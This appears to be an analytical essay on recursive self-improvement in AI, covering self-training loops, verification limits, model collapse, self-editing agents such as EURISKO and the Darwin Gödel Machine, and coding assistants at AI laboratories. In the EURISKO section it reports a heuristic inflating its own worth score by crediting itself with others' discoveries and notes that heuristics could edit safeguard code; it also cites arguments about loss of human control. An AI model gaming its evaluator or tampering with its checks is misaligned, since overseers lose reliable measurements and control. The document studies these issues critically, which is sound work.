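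Yudkowsky had anticipated the reply that Go, unlike much of the world, is a closed system. He answered that people had the same information about the game and still took centuries to learn what the program learned in three days.

Language models have since provided some support for both Yudkowsky and Hanson. A single general design now handles tasks from translation to mathematical proof, which fits Yudkowsky's emphasis on architecture. But these models gained their abilities by learning from accumulated human knowledge, which Hanson had emphasised and AlphaGo Zero did without. The exchange settles little about RSI itself, because neither of them claimed that AlphaGo Zero had become better at improving itself.

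### Language models that train on their own answers

The rules of Go determine who won each game. Most questions people ask a language model have no comparable rules for judging the answer, so a model that trains on its own answers needs another way to tell good ones from bad. In the basic method, the model generates answers, a filter keeps the good ones, and the model trains on those. Versions of this method differ mainly in where the filter comes from.

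STaR, a method from 2022, checks a model's output against an answer key. As Chen and colleagues describe it, the model writes out its reasoning for each question, trains on the reasoning that ends in the correct answer, and starts again. People supply the questions and the answers. Because the filter checks only the final answer, it also lets through faulty reasoning that reaches the correct answer by luck.

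Self-rewarding language models, from 2024, no longer needed an answer key. The same model writes several answers and scores them, and training then pushes it towards the highest-scoring answers and away from the lowest. Since one model does both the writing and the judging, both can improve together. Chen and colleagues call this the first widely noted case of "a genuinely recursive training loop". But a model that has learned something false will tend to give high scores to answers that repeat it. A later study they cite found that basing rewards on a model's confidence over-rewards its most confident mistakes.

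In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) had the same model write the questions and answer them. As proposer, it writes short Python programs and inputs for them, and a computer runs each program to get the true output. As solver, it does one of three tasks, and the computer checks every answer. It predicts the output from the program and the input, finds an input that would give a certain output, or reconstructs the program from examples of what it does.

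The proposer's reward is $1 - \bar r$, where $\bar r$ is the solver's success rate over several attempts, but it is zero if the solver always fails or always succeeds. A task that the solver gets right once in eight attempts has a reward of 0.875, and one that it gets right half the time has 0.5. The proposer therefore does best by writing tasks that the solver can only just manage, and those tasks get harder as the solver improves.

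A coding model with 7 billion parameters (weights) raised its average score on coding and mathematics tests from 40.2 to 50.4. Most of the gain was in mathematics, where its score rose from 23.9 to 39.1 even though it had practised only on code. Gains increased with model size, from 5.7 points with 3 billion parameters to 10.2 with 7 billion and 13.2 with 14 billion.

"Zero data" here means no data beyond what the model had already learned from, which was a huge amount of human writing. In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, Cowsik, Dolev and Li (2026) instead started two models from random weights. One writes programs for a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program, and the other learns to predict the output. Neither trains on natural data, yet the second model's errors on natural data fall predictably as the pair use more computing power. This early proof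 of concept suggests that such a loop doesn't have to start from human text.

### Where the gains level off

Most of these loops stop improving early. In *Absolute Zero*, the smallest coding model appeared to level off on tasks like those it practised, while the two larger ones were still improving after 200 training steps. *Dr. Zero* (2026), which applies the idea to models that search for information, reports little or no improvement after the second round. *π-Play* (2026) adds a teacher with access to extra information and learns faster, but also levels off after two rounds. R-Zero, in which a Challenger model sets problems and a Solver's most common answer is treated as correct, peaks at round two and then gets worse.

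*MM-Zero* (2026), which trains models that handle images as well as text, is one exception. One model's score on visual mathematics rose from 50.7 to 54.1 per cent in three rounds, and average accuracy was still improving at round five.

These figures are hard to compare because a "round" can be almost any amount of training. The models are also small, mostly 3 to 14 billion parameters, and the leading laboratories publish little about their own loops. Larger models gained more in *Absolute Zero*, so a small model's plateau after two rounds is weak evidence about what a much larger one would do.

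### The generation–verification gap

The plateaus occur partly because a model can learn from its own answers only where something can judge them more reliably than the model can produce correct ones. The difference between these two abilities is called the generation–verification gap. It is often large. For example, checking a completed sudoku is much easier than solving one.

Suppose a model answers a fraction $p$ of questions correctly, and a filter keeps a fraction $a$ of the right answers and a fraction $b$ of the wrong ones. Among the answers it keeps, the ratio of right to wrong is

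$$\frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{a}{b}.$$

With $p = 0.2$, there is one right answer for every four wrong ones. A filter that keeps 90 per cent of the right answers and 10 per cent of the wrong ones multiplies that ratio by nine. The kept answers are then nine right for every four wrong, or 69 per cent correct. A filter that keeps equal shares of both doesn't change the ratio, and the model learns nothing about which answers are right.

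Suppose training makes the model as good as the answers it trained on, so it is right 69 per cent of the time. If the filter's mistakes were random, another round would multiply the ratio of right to wrong answers by nine again and bring the model to 95 per cent. But a fixed filter tends to repeat its mistakes. It accepts the same kinds of wrong answers in the second round as it did in the first, along with all the right ones. Then $a/b$ is one and the model stays at 69 per cent. Real training is messier, but this is roughly how a model trained on its own output can improve quickly and then stop.

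In *J-Zero*, Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026) tested whether a better judge would help. Their loop has a Challenger that sets tasks, a Solver that answers them and a Judge that scores the answers. When they kept the Judge fixed, the Solver improved for about three rounds and then levelled off. When they trained the Judge as well, the Solver was still improving at round ten. By then the loop with the fixed Judge was 1.7 points behind on tasks with checkable answers, and 4.4 points behind on open-ended ones such as creative writing.

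Training a judge on its own judgements would only entrench them, so Chu and colleagues needed pairs of answers in which they could expect one to be better without using the Judge. In some pairs, the Solver's answer should beat the Challenger's, because only the Solver has been trained to answer tasks. In others, an answer assembled from the Solver's solutions to smaller parts of a task should beat its attempt at the whole task in one go. They checked these expectations by having an outside model, Claude Opus 4.8, compare the answers in each pair. It rated the Solver's answer above the Challenger's 88 per cent of the time at first and about 66 per cent later, as the tasks got harder. It rated the assembled answer higher only 21 per cent of the time in the first round, so most of those pairs were labelled wrongly, but more than half the time from the fourth round on.

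Part of the improver does improve here, and this makes a measurable difference. But the Judge started as a ready-made model for scoring answers, so the loop's initial standard of quality came from outside it. Over ten rounds, scores rose by 9.5 points on checkable tasks and 11.2 on open-ended ones, or about a point a round. Chu and colleagues report that the scores keep rising, but that doesn't mean that they rise faster with each round.

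*Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (2025) likewise describes a model's improvement as limited by the quality of the model that scores it when there are no answers to check against. *G-Zero* (2026) tries to do without a judge on open-ended tasks. One model writes a question and a helpful hint, and the other learns to prefer the answer it gave with the hint to the one it gave without it. In Chu and colleagues' comparison, the gain from this method on open-ended tasks peaked at only one or two points.

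In their survey, Chen and colleagues rank the available filters from most to least reliable: proof checkers, running code against tests, trained judges, and a model's own confidence. The loops with the strongest demonstrated gains tend to use filters near the top of this ranking, though Chen and colleagues present this as a pattern they noticed, not a measured law.

A reliable filter isn't enough by itself, either. In one experiment the survey cites, a coding model trained on real pass-or-fail results improved steadily and then collapsed within the same run, sometimes to almost no correct answers.

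Another way to keep the gap open is to bring in a stronger judge from outside. Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, did this for a food-delivery company's customer-service agent, and they call their system "grounded" RSI. Over five rounds, the share of conversations with confirmed failures fell from 6.42 to 1.97 per cent, against 4.60 per cent for GPT-5.4, the model the agent was meant to replace. However, as Jiang and colleagues acknowledge, a leading model from another company finds the failures, diagnoses them and drafts the repairs, and a person approves every release. The agent learns from its own mistakes, but the model that finds them isn't part of what improves, so the system is less self-improving than the label suggests.

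### Model collapse

If a loop has a weak filter, or none, the model can get worse instead of levelling off. Suppose one in a hundred of a model's answers is of some unusual kind, and the next model trains on a hundred of its answers. The chance that the sample contains none of the unusual ones is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37 per cent. The next model would then have no examples of that kind to learn from, and would rarely produce any itself. Over enough rounds, other rare kinds of answer disappear too, until the model produces only what was already common.

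In the best-known experiments on this "model collapse", Shumailov and colleagues reported in *Nature* that models trained repeatedly on their own output lose the rare parts of the original data and then degenerate. Chen and colleagues treat that result as the pessimistic end of an unresolved dispute. There is also a theoretical argument on the pessimistic side that variety must decay if the share of information from outside the loop shrinks towards zero.

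Later work on the other side treats collapse as an engineering problem. Mixing in real data and rewarding variety both slow it. Some image-generating models can train on their own pictures as long as their makers stop flaws from accumulating. One study of self-play found that loops collapse by default unless their designers both control what enters the training set and keep the reward tied to something real. The survey concludes that purely closed loops do degrade, but that developers don't have to use them. Researchers don't yet know how little outside information is enough to prevent collapse.

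AlphaGo Zero trained only on its own games and didn't collapse, but it isn't a real counterexample because the rules of Go supplied information from outside the model. They gave every game a correct result, however strange the play. Silver and colleagues also added random noise to the move probabilities so that the program would keep trying unusual moves.

Designers of language-model loops use similar precautions. STaR restarts training from the original model each round instead of continuing to train the previous round's model. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) adds a small number of human examples to R-Zero's loop. In *J-Zero* the Challenger loses reward for setting near-duplicate questions. This addresses a related problem, in which the answers stay varied but the questions don't, because the Challenger has found a narrow type of task that reliably earns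 reward.

A filter for correctness can stop errors from building up, but it can't restore correct, unusual answers that the model no longer gives.

### Does the improver improve?

One argument for counting these loops as RSI is that each round's model makes the next round's data, and better data make a better model. The model is clearly part of the improver, and it is getting better. AlphaGo Zero also did this with nobody reviewing its changes, so it meets the closed-loop criterion within a run.

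The objection to counting such a model is that its method of improvement stays the same. After 29 million games, AlphaGo Zero was probably the strongest Go player there had ever been, but it couldn't suggest changes to its own training, such as a better learning rate. Yampolskiy excluded genetic algorithms from RSI for much the same reason. AlphaGo Zero also still needed humans. Without DeepMind's staff, it could have kept improving at Go until the training run ended, but nobody would have designed its successor.

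Both descriptions are accurate, and Yudkowsky's Intel test is a more useful way to choose between them than arguing about which part is "really" the improver. His test compares chip engineers given older computers with those given newer ones. The equivalent here is to train one copy of an untrained model on material from an early round and another copy on material from a late round, then see which learns more.

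Schröder (2026), in *The Frontier Must Grow*, ran almost exactly this experiment on a small scale. A model with 4 billion parameters writes short Lua programs and predicts each program's output four times. Any program it mispredicts at least once goes into a pool, labeled with its true output. A fresh copy of the original model then trains on the whole pool, and that trained copy writes the next batch. The pool grows from 300 programs to 900 and then 2,100.

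On a test of 2,340 new programs, the original model scored 8.3 per cent, and the models from the three rounds of training scored 8.7, 13.8 and 16.7 per cent. This doubling is weak evidence of self-improvement, because most of the gain came from having more data, and the later models' better choice of programs added at most a little. When Schröder trained the original model just once, on 2,100 programs that it had written and got wrong, it scored 14.6 per cent. That is 2.1 points below the third round's score, but the margin of error on the difference runs from slightly below zero to 4.6 points, so there may be no real difference.

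Schröder distinguishes the loop's recursive structure, in which each model chooses data for the next, from two further claims that the experiment doesn't show. One is that this recursion works better than collecting the same amount of data at once, and the other is that the rate of improvement increases. If anything, the rate fell at the end. The second round gained 5.0 points from 600 new programs, and the third gained 2.9 from 1,200. Schröder had registered the experiments as RSI1 to RSI4 and renamed them S1 to S4 for the paper.

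The study also shows how measurements of such loops can mislead. On an earlier exam, made up only of programs that the original model had failed, every round appeared to bring a clear gain. The new exam showed that the first round had brought almost none. A model fails some questions through bad luck, so it will usually do better on a second try at its past failures without having learned anything. The original model also scored at least 47 per cent when it could reason step by step before answering, so the loop had mainly taught it to guess quickly what it could often already work out.

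AlphaGo Zero would almost certainly pass the test that Schröder's loop failed. A search guided by random weights finds moves only slightly better than random play, and it is hard to see how any number of games at that level could produce a champion, so the later rounds needed the earlier ones. J-Zero passes a partial version of the test, since training the Judge raised the scores the Solver could reach. In both cases there is good reason to say that the ability to make improvements improved, which is all the basic definition of RSI requires. But that ability improved only within one game or one family of tasks, and the gains show no sign of growing.

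A version of Schröder's comparison would give a stronger result if, with equal data and computing power, the same untrained model learned more from each round's material than from the previous round's, and if that advantage grew every round. Someone could still object that people wrote the training method. To answer that, the model would have to get better at something the loop never trained it to do. For example, a model that had been through the Lua loop might run the same loop in an unfamiliar programming language and gain more from each program than the original model could. Or it might propose a change that made the training method work better than the version its makers chose.

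## Does an agent that rewrites its own code count?

AlphaGo Zero and Schröder's Lua loop each improved a model by a method that people had written and the loop couldn't change. Other systems can change at least part of their method, because they edit their own rules, their own code or the software around a language model. These systems are closer to what Yudkowsky meant by recursive self-improvement (RSI) in 2008, which makes them a fair test of the first criterion, a closed loop.

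A loop can stay open because the improvement goes to another system and never returns to the one that made it, or because a person has to decide whether a change is an improvement. A system can have one of these problems without the other.

### EURISKO and its rules about rules

The computer scientist Douglas Lenat made one of the earliest serious attempts with EURISKO, a program he began planning in 1976. As Lenat explained in *EURISKO* (1983), it ran on heuristics, or rules of thumb, such as "if an operation has often succeeded, try to generalise it". A heuristic could apply to a ship design, a mathematical concept or another heuristic.

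This was harder than Lenat had expected. An earlier program, AM, had found mathematical concepts by making small changes to short pieces of code, but similar changes to a heuristic nearly always made it useless. Lenat therefore split each heuristic into dozens of labelled parts, such as a quick test of whether it might be relevant, a slower test of whether it really was, and the action to take. A small change to one part usually produced a heuristic that at least made sense.

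In one run, a heuristic called H12 had succeeded so often that another heuristic led EURISKO to try generalising it. EURISKO replaced an AND in H12's quick test with an OR. The new version passed the quick test much more often but was relevant no more often than before, so EURISKO deleted it. It then wrote several heuristics that would have prevented the mistake, including one against replacing AND with OR in a condition. It followed each one only some of the time, recorded the results, and kept two. This is a small but real case of a program getting better at making improvements.

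EURISKO's best-known success was in Traveller, a war game whose players spend a trillion credits on a fleet of spaceships. The program simulated battles between fleets, compared winners with losers, and turned the differences into design rules. In the 1981 national tournament, most players brought about 20 huge ships with enormous guns. EURISKO won with 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. The organisers changed the rules, and EURISKO won again in 1982 with ships that were mostly fast and had no armour.

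Many of EURISKO's ideas exploited loopholes. Under the 1981 rules, a hit on a ship's crew cut it to the next lower power of ten, so EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 crew and gave them 101. After the first hit, they still had 100.

A program that is good at finding loopholes in a rulebook may also find them in its own scoring. EURISKO rated each heuristic's worth from 0 to 1,000, and H59, a heuristic it had written itself, quickly reached 999. Lenat found that when a highly rated conjecture appeared, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. The heuristics could edit code, including the code of any safeguard, so Lenat eventually barred them from editing a small core of the program.

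Lenat had also hoped that EURISKO would rewrite the code that controlled the whole process, but this "always resulted in bugs". EURISKO started with about 50 mathematical heuristics and produced 11 valuable new ones in some 500 hours of running. None was a powerful heuristic specific to set theory or number theory.

Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that EURISKO "ran out of steam" and that Lenat couldn't push it further. Yudkowsky thought each self-improvement led to too few new ones because the program found its changes blindly or by following simple rules. Lenat turned to Cyc, a long project to give a computer common-sense knowledge.

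### The Gödel machine waits for a proof

EURISKO tried a change and then evaluated the results. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a 2003 design, would change itself only after proving that the change was worth making.

The machine starts with some program for doing its job and a second program that searches for proofs. Its designers supply axioms that describe its hardware, its own initial code, what it knows about its surroundings, and the reward it should maximise. It replaces its code with a new version only when it has proved that

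$$U(\text{switch now}) > U(\text{keep searching}),$$

where $U$ is the total reward it can expect. The right-hand side includes the value of anything better that it might find later, so the machine would pass up a quick gain if waiting were worth more. It could replace any of its software on these terms, including the proof searcher.

Nobody has built a full Gödel machine. Schlak (2026), in *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?*, attributes this to the difficulty of constructing the proofs it needs. Gödel's incompleteness theorem sets a deeper limit. Any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic contains true statements it can't prove, so even with unlimited computing power the machine would have to ignore some changes that would help. The practical problem is worse for neural networks, because researchers can rarely prove that a new training recipe will work better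 and have to try it to find out.

Requiring a proof of improvement would have stopped H59 only if the reward was well chosen. If Lenat had defined success as a high worth score, H59 could have proved that adding its name to discoveries it hadn't made was an improvement. The Gödel machine itself determines whether a change serves its goal, but people choose that goal beforehand.

### Agents that edit their own scaffold

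Recent systems have gone back to trial and error, with a language model suggesting the changes. A model usually works inside a scaffold, which is the code, prompts and tools that let it act as an agent. The scaffold is ordinary software that the model can read and edit.

Eric Zelikman and colleagues published the Self-Taught Optimizer, or STOP, in 2023. It starts with a short program, called an improver, that prompts a language model for several better versions of another program, scores them and returns the best. The researchers then ran the improver on its own code. The new improver produced better programs than the original when the language model was GPT-4, but the same process made the improver worse with the weaker GPT-3.5. Zelikman and colleagues wrote that this was not full recursive self-improvement, because the language model itself never changed.

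The Darwin Gödel Machine (2025), by Jenny Zhang, Jeff Clune and others, replaces Schmidhuber's proof with a test. It works as follows.

1. An archive holds every working version of a coding agent so far. It starts with just one.
2. The system picks a parent from the archive, usually but not always one that has scored well.
3. The parent reads records of tasks that it failed, proposes a change to its own code, and makes the change.
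4. The new agent tries a set of programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored lower than its parent.

Step 4 keeps mediocre agents because some turn out to be ancestors of good ones. After 80 rounds, the best agent's score had risen from 20 to 50 per cent on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, and from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on Polyglot, another coding test. The agents had given themselves better editing tools and ways to compare several attempted solutions.

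Zhang and colleagues also ran a version in which the original agent did all the rewriting, and it improved less. This comparison matters here because it suggests that the later agents were better at making improvements as well as better at the test. The researchers reasoned that editing an agent is itself a programming job, so an agent that gets better at programming should also get better at improving agents. The same reasoning wouldn't apply to an agent that was getting better at poetry.

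The agent's underlying language model stayed the same throughout, as in STOP, and so did the rules for choosing parents and running tests. Chen and colleagues find in their survey that such systems almost always evolve only one carefully isolated component. They also cite a benchmark of "skills", written procedures that an agent loads when it needs them. Skills written by humans raised agents' success rates by 16.2 percentage points, while those written by language models brought no measurable gain.

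### Where the improvement goes

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, edits a program that engineers give it rather than editing itself. The engineers also supply an evaluator that scores programs automatically. Google's Gemini models suggest changes, the evaluator scores the results, and the best programs go into the prompts for later suggestions.

One of the programs multiplies matrices during Gemini's training. AlphaEvolve made it 23 per cent faster on average, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1 per cent. AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini, so the improvement benefits the system that made it. Chen and colleagues call this the clearest existing example of AI output compounding into AI development.

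Calling these gains "compounding" is generous. Even if a 1 per cent saving made the next AlphaEvolve 1 per cent better at finding savings, which is optimistic, the next round would save only an extra hundredth of a percentage point. AlphaEvolve has found other savings, including a scheduling rule that recovers about 0.7 per cent of Google's computing resources, but DeepMind describes the gains as moderate in its paper and says the feedback takes months. People also have to put the new code into use and train the next model.

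Karpathy's "autoresearch" experiment of March 2026 is nearly the reverse case. Kahn (2026) reports in *The Karpathy Loop* that an AI coding agent spent two days trying to speed up the training of a small language model. The agent could edit only one file, had one score to improve and a fixed time limit for each experiment, and worked from instructions Karpathy had written. In 700 experiments, it found 20 changes that helped. When Karpathy applied all 20 to a somewhat larger model, that model trained 11 per cent faster.

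Nobody approved the changes one by one, but they did not improve the agent itself. As Kahn points out, it was tuning a different and much simpler model, with only 630 lines of training code. Some critics thought this was a rediscovery of AutoML, an older family of methods that search automatically for good model designs and settings. Karpathy replied that those earlier searches were far weaker, because a language model can write any code, learn from previous experiments and look things up on the internet.

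Karpathy expects every leading laboratory to do this on its own models, with swarms of agents testing ideas on small models and applying the best ideas to larger ones. If a laboratory applied them to the model that runs the agents, the improvement would become recursive. The agents might do exactly the same work as in Karpathy's experiment, and the only difference would be which model received the improvements.

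### Who decides what counts as better

Chen and colleagues grade systems by who checks the improvements. With a "human in the loop", a person reviews each change, as when a programmer reads AI-written code. With a "human on the loop", a test or another model scores the changes automatically, while people audit the outcomes and decide what to release. The third grade is the closed loop. Most of the research they survey has a human on the loop.

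The grades are useful, but a system's grade depends on the period considered. Lenat let EURISKO run overnight and went through its heuristics every twelve hours or so, removing bad ones and rewarding good ones, so its loop was closed over one night but had a human on it over a week. AlphaGo Zero's loop stayed closed for 40 days, and then someone at DeepMind looked at the result and decided what to do next.

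Chen and colleagues draw a more important line between bounded self-refinement and open-ended RSI. A bounded system improves against a fixed, external evaluator, such as a test, judge or proof checker, that decides whether a change is an improvement. An open-ended system also changes the evaluator or the process that produces improvements. Nearly all of the 1,250 papers are about bounded systems. Although 318 of the papers are about improving evaluators, a closed loop that rewrites its own definition of "better" is very rare.

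| System | What it can rewrite | What decides whether a change is better |
|---|---|---|
| EURISKO | Its heuristics and the terms it states them in | Simulations and its own worth scores, then Lenat |
| Gödel machine (never fully built) | Any of its own software | A proof about a reward that people chose |
| STOP | The improver program | Scores on tasks that people chose |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's own code | Coding benchmarks |
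| AlphaEvolve | Programs that engineers give it | An automatic scorer that engineers supply |
| Autoresearch | Another model's training code | That model's test score |

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *System for Recursive Self-Improving Systems Themselves*, found a similar pattern in 45 recent systems. In 69 per cent of them, the loop measures improvement against something a machine can check, such as an answer key or a set of software tests. They also note that the procedure that improves the system is nearly always a fixed program, which is not itself improved.

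Tan and colleagues' own system, MetaRSI-v1, is meant to fix this. One part edits the training data, another the scaffold, and a third the model's weights. A higher-level agent chooses their order and rewrites how each one diagnoses failures and proposes changes. Yet the final evaluator is sealed off from all of them. Lenat protected part of EURISKO for much the same reason, and some safety researchers cited in the survey now argue that a program can reach any control inside its own running code.

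The closest thing to an exception is A-Evolve-Training. According to Chen and colleagues, it ran the later stages of training for a 30-billion-parameter model, over four rounds and several weeks, without human involvement. It proposed changes to the data and training recipe, launched the runs, read the results and chose what to keep. It scored 0.86 on a public leaderboard, against 0.87 for the best human entry, and came eighth out of roughly 4,000.

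Partway through A-Evolve-Training's run, the system's internal score kept reaching new highs while its score on an external test stayed flat. The system then began counting a high internal score against a candidate. This is a real advance over EURISKO, in which Lenat had to notice that H59's score was meaningless. But A-Evolve-Training could detect the problem only because it had the external test to compare the score with, and people had chosen that test.

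Zitong Yang, who wrote a doctoral thesis on self-improving AI, told Schlak that "the real gap on the way to autonomous systems is verification". He adds that people still choose which part of the code the AI should improve. Verification also limits models that train on their own answers. Clune is more hopeful. He thinks solutions exist for all the obstacles and need only refinement, and he puts the chance of self-improving AI at about 10 per cent within two years and 50 per cent within five. He co-founded Recursive Superintelligence, which has raised more than $650 million to build it.

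The survey's definition of open-ended RSI is stricter than the basic idea requires. Good's ultraintelligent machines could all pursue the same goal, judged by the same standard, and still get better at designing their successors. A fixed evaluator eventually limits improvement, because an agent that scores 100 per cent on a coding benchmark can learn nothing more from it, but until then the agent can keep getting better at improving itself. A system that controls its own evaluator may be further from real improvement, as H59 was.

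### What is the "self"?

Some writers wouldn't count any of these recent systems, even with a perfect evaluator, because the systems don't change the model that makes the changes. In *The Term Recursive Self-Improvement Is Often Used Incorrectly*, Lermen would reserve the term for an AI that understands how its own thinking works and edits it directly. If such an AI found its working memory too small for research, it would enlarge that memory. A present-day model can't read its own workings, so it would have to adjust data and settings and see what happened, much as human researchers do.

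Lermen thinks direct self-editing would have very fast feedback and would very likely lead to a rapid takeoff. Automated research would be slower, and each generation of AI would face the problem of getting its successor to share its goals. Lermen still expects automated research to speed up AI development substantially, and thinks either route leads by default to people losing control.

A post on the forum LessWrong, *What do people mean by “recursive self-improvement”?*, divides recursive self-improvement (RSI) into "easy" and "hard" kinds. In easy RSI, AI systems replace human researchers and develop better AI, as when GPT-5 trains GPT-6 from scratch. In hard RSI, an AI changes its own design, beyond adjusting its weights, and keeps exactly the same memories and goals. GPT-5 would achieve this if it turned itself into a more efficient kind of network without losing anything it knew. The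 post suggests that hard RSI may be impossible with neural networks.

The post and Lermen's essay both set strict criteria, but the post requires the system to survive the change intact, while Lermen requires it to understand what it is changing. Survival is a poor test of self-improvement, because a compiler that compiles itself would pass if it were an AI, even though it gets no better at finding improvements.

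Understanding is a more promising requirement, because a system that knows why it is failing doesn't have to guess at a fix. But a system can have access to its own workings without understanding them. EURISKO had explicit descriptions of its control loop and of about half its own functions, and it could explain to a user what it was doing and why. Its changes to the control code still broke the program, which Lenat blamed on its poor grasp of programming and of how learning works. Today's models are far better at programming but have hardly any view of their own workings.

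Improvement may not need this kind of understanding. Over the past fifteen years, people have made neural networks much better without being able to read them, mostly by trying things and measuring the results. An AI that did the same work faster, and used each new model to speed it up further, would fail Lermen's test but could still improve very quickly.

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler described "recursive technology improvement", in which many AI systems take over the tasks of AI research and the whole development process gets better at developing AI. No single agent has to rewrite itself. Clark's "prosaic" RSI, a compounding speedup of the laboratories, is a later version of the same idea. On this view, it hardly matters that AlphaEvolve can't edit its own weights, because the improvement is in Google's AI research as a whole.

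A drawback of this view is that the "self" can include almost anything. Karpathy stretched it to cover the entire history of computing. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) asks what the self is and argues that where people draw a system's boundary affects what they think it can do. The AI agents in what looks like a research community are often all copies of one trained model. Salvaggio argues that they tend to converge on the same tasks when left in a loop with no new input, like a microphone picking up its own loudspeaker until the sound turns to noise.

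A sensible response is to count everything the loop needs to keep improving as part of the improver, and then ask how much of it is getting better. For the Darwin Gödel Machine, that includes the language model and the benchmark as well as the code that the agent edits. The language model, a large and important part of the improver, stayed the same.

### Why a closed loop isn't enough

EURISKO nearly meets the first criterion in full. Running overnight, it proposed changes to its own heuristics, tested them and adopted the ones that worked, without human review. Some of these changes made it better at finding further improvements. By Yudkowsky's account, its self-improvement still stalled. If a closed loop were enough for RSI in any sense that ought to impress or worry people, EURISKO would have achieved it in the early 1980s, when it won two war-game tournaments.

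Lenat's morning visits helped EURISKO improve, because some of the faulty design rules he removed would have wasted enormous amounts of time before the program corrected them. He claimed about 60 per cent of the credit for the 1981 win and said that neither he nor EURISKO could have won alone. One could object that his visits kept the loop open, and that EURISKO therefore proves nothing about closed loops. Without the visits, the loop would have been more closed, but the program would have improved more slowly.

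An experiment in the survey supports the same conclusion. Chen and colleagues describe how language models from three companies criticised and revised their own answers for ten rounds with no outside information. The amount of new information in each revision fell by 55 per cent, and the models mostly reworded what they already had. Adding a single outside check in the third round restarted their progress.

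Whether a loop is closed does not determine how much the system improves. STOP's loop was closed with both GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, but its improver got better with GPT-4 and worse with GPT-3.5. EURISKO made edits such as swapping an AND for an OR, whereas a current model can draw on everything it has learned about programming to propose changes. Someone who rebuilt EURISKO around such a model might get much further than Lenat did, even though the loop would be no more closed than the original.

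## Do engineers working with coding assistants count?

EURISKO ran its self-improvement loop without people for a night at a time, and it still stalled. At the leading AI laboratories, people remain in the loop. An engineer describes a change to a coding assistant, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, which writes the code, runs it and fixes what breaks. The engineer then reviews the result. Much of the software changed this way is used to build the next model, and the laboratories report that the whole process is speeding up.

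In his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman wrote that existing tools would help people build better AI systems, and called this "a larval version of recursive self-improvement". He accepted that it was different from an AI updating its own code completely autonomously. In February 2026 OpenAI described GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, as "instrumental in creating itself". Staff had used early versions to find bugs in its training, manage its deployment and diagnose its test results.

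Both statements are probably true, but neither shows how much the help mattered, because "instrumental" could describe an assistant that saved a week or one that saved six months.

### Four quantities that people mix up

Anthropic has published more numbers than OpenAI, but they measure different things. Claims that AI is speeding up AI research usually rest on one of these:

- Code share: the fraction of new code that AI wrote.
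- Output per engineer: how much code each person gets into the product.
- Uplift: how much faster or more productive people are with AI than without it.
- Capability progress: how quickly the laboratory's models get better.

The AI share of code, output per engineer, uplift and the pace of capability progress can each rise without the others. If AI wrote all of a laboratory's code only as fast as people used to write it, the code share would be 100 per cent and nothing would have sped up. If the AI's code used twice as many lines to do the same work, output per engineer, measured in lines, would double with no uplift. Researchers who work faster may still have to wait for chips to run their experiments on, so uplift doesn't necessarily speed up capability progress. Capability progress can also speed up because of a clever idea or a bigger budget, with no help from AI.

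Suppose coding takes 30 of every 100 hours of research, and an assistant makes it ten times faster. The coding now takes 3 hours and everything else still takes 70, so work that used to take 100 hours takes 73. The research as a whole goes 100/73, or about 1.37, times as fast. In general, if a fraction $p$ of the work becomes $s$ times faster, the whole becomes

$$\frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

times faster. Even if coding took no time at all, the research would go only 1.43 times as fast, because people would still need 70 hours to choose experiments, wait for them and interpret the results.

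### How much code Claude writes

Before Anthropic released Claude Code as a research preview in February 2025, Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase. That share had passed 80 per cent by May 2026. According to Anthropic's October 2026 securities filing, Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of code contributions in September. The May figure excludes scripts and experimental code. Anthropic considers it conservative because the company's tracking has gaps and other automatic tools wrote some of the remaining lines.

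Output per engineer stayed flat from 2021 to 2024 and then climbed. By the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. If Claude wrote 80 per cent of that code, the other 20 per cent would still be 1.6 times what each engineer produced in 2024, even though some engineers had stopped typing code altogether. Much of that 20 per cent was probably not handwritten either.

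Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". The overstatement is even clearer in the third quarter, when each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day as in 2024, according to the October filing. The two documents may not count code in quite the same way, but it is hard to believe that research at Anthropic became five times faster between spring and summer.

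Some of this code also has little to do with building the next model. In April 2026 Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's API by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. The fixes help customers, but nobody would have spent four years on them, so they shouldn't be counted as four years of research time saved.

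In a July note, METR researcher Kwa (2026) tried to estimate the uplift from the amount of code. If coding and other work each took half of a researcher's time, and every project needed both in fixed proportions, then even instantaneous coding could only double the number of projects, and therefore the amount of code. Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much, so at least one of those assumptions must be wrong. One possibility is that researchers can partly replace other work with code, for example by testing five ideas instead of thinking hard about which one to test. In a standard economic model of that kind, output is the geometric mean of the two kinds of work, and eight times the code gives $\sqrt{8}$, or about 2.8, times the research.

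Kwa concludes that coding agents alone give Anthropic's researchers an uplift of more than two, provided that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. Others at METR disagree. One reader of Kwa's note suggested that teams may now try out more ideas in code but find good ones about as often as before, in which case much of the extra code adds little. The estimate also depends on how much of the job was coding to begin with. If it was 30 per cent instead of half, the same model gives an uplift of about 1.9. In another July note, METR (2026) describes code production as "difficult to map to productivity in R&D", which seems the safer conclusion.

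### Tests of Claude as a researcher

Anthropic's other evidence concerns the quality of Claude's work. When tested on speeding up the training code for a small AI system, Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. Anthropic warns against reading the 52 as a real training speedup, because the result depends on how much the starting code can be improved. AlphaEvolve cut Gemini's actual training time by only 1 per cent. Comparing the Claude models with each other is more informative, because they all started from the same code.

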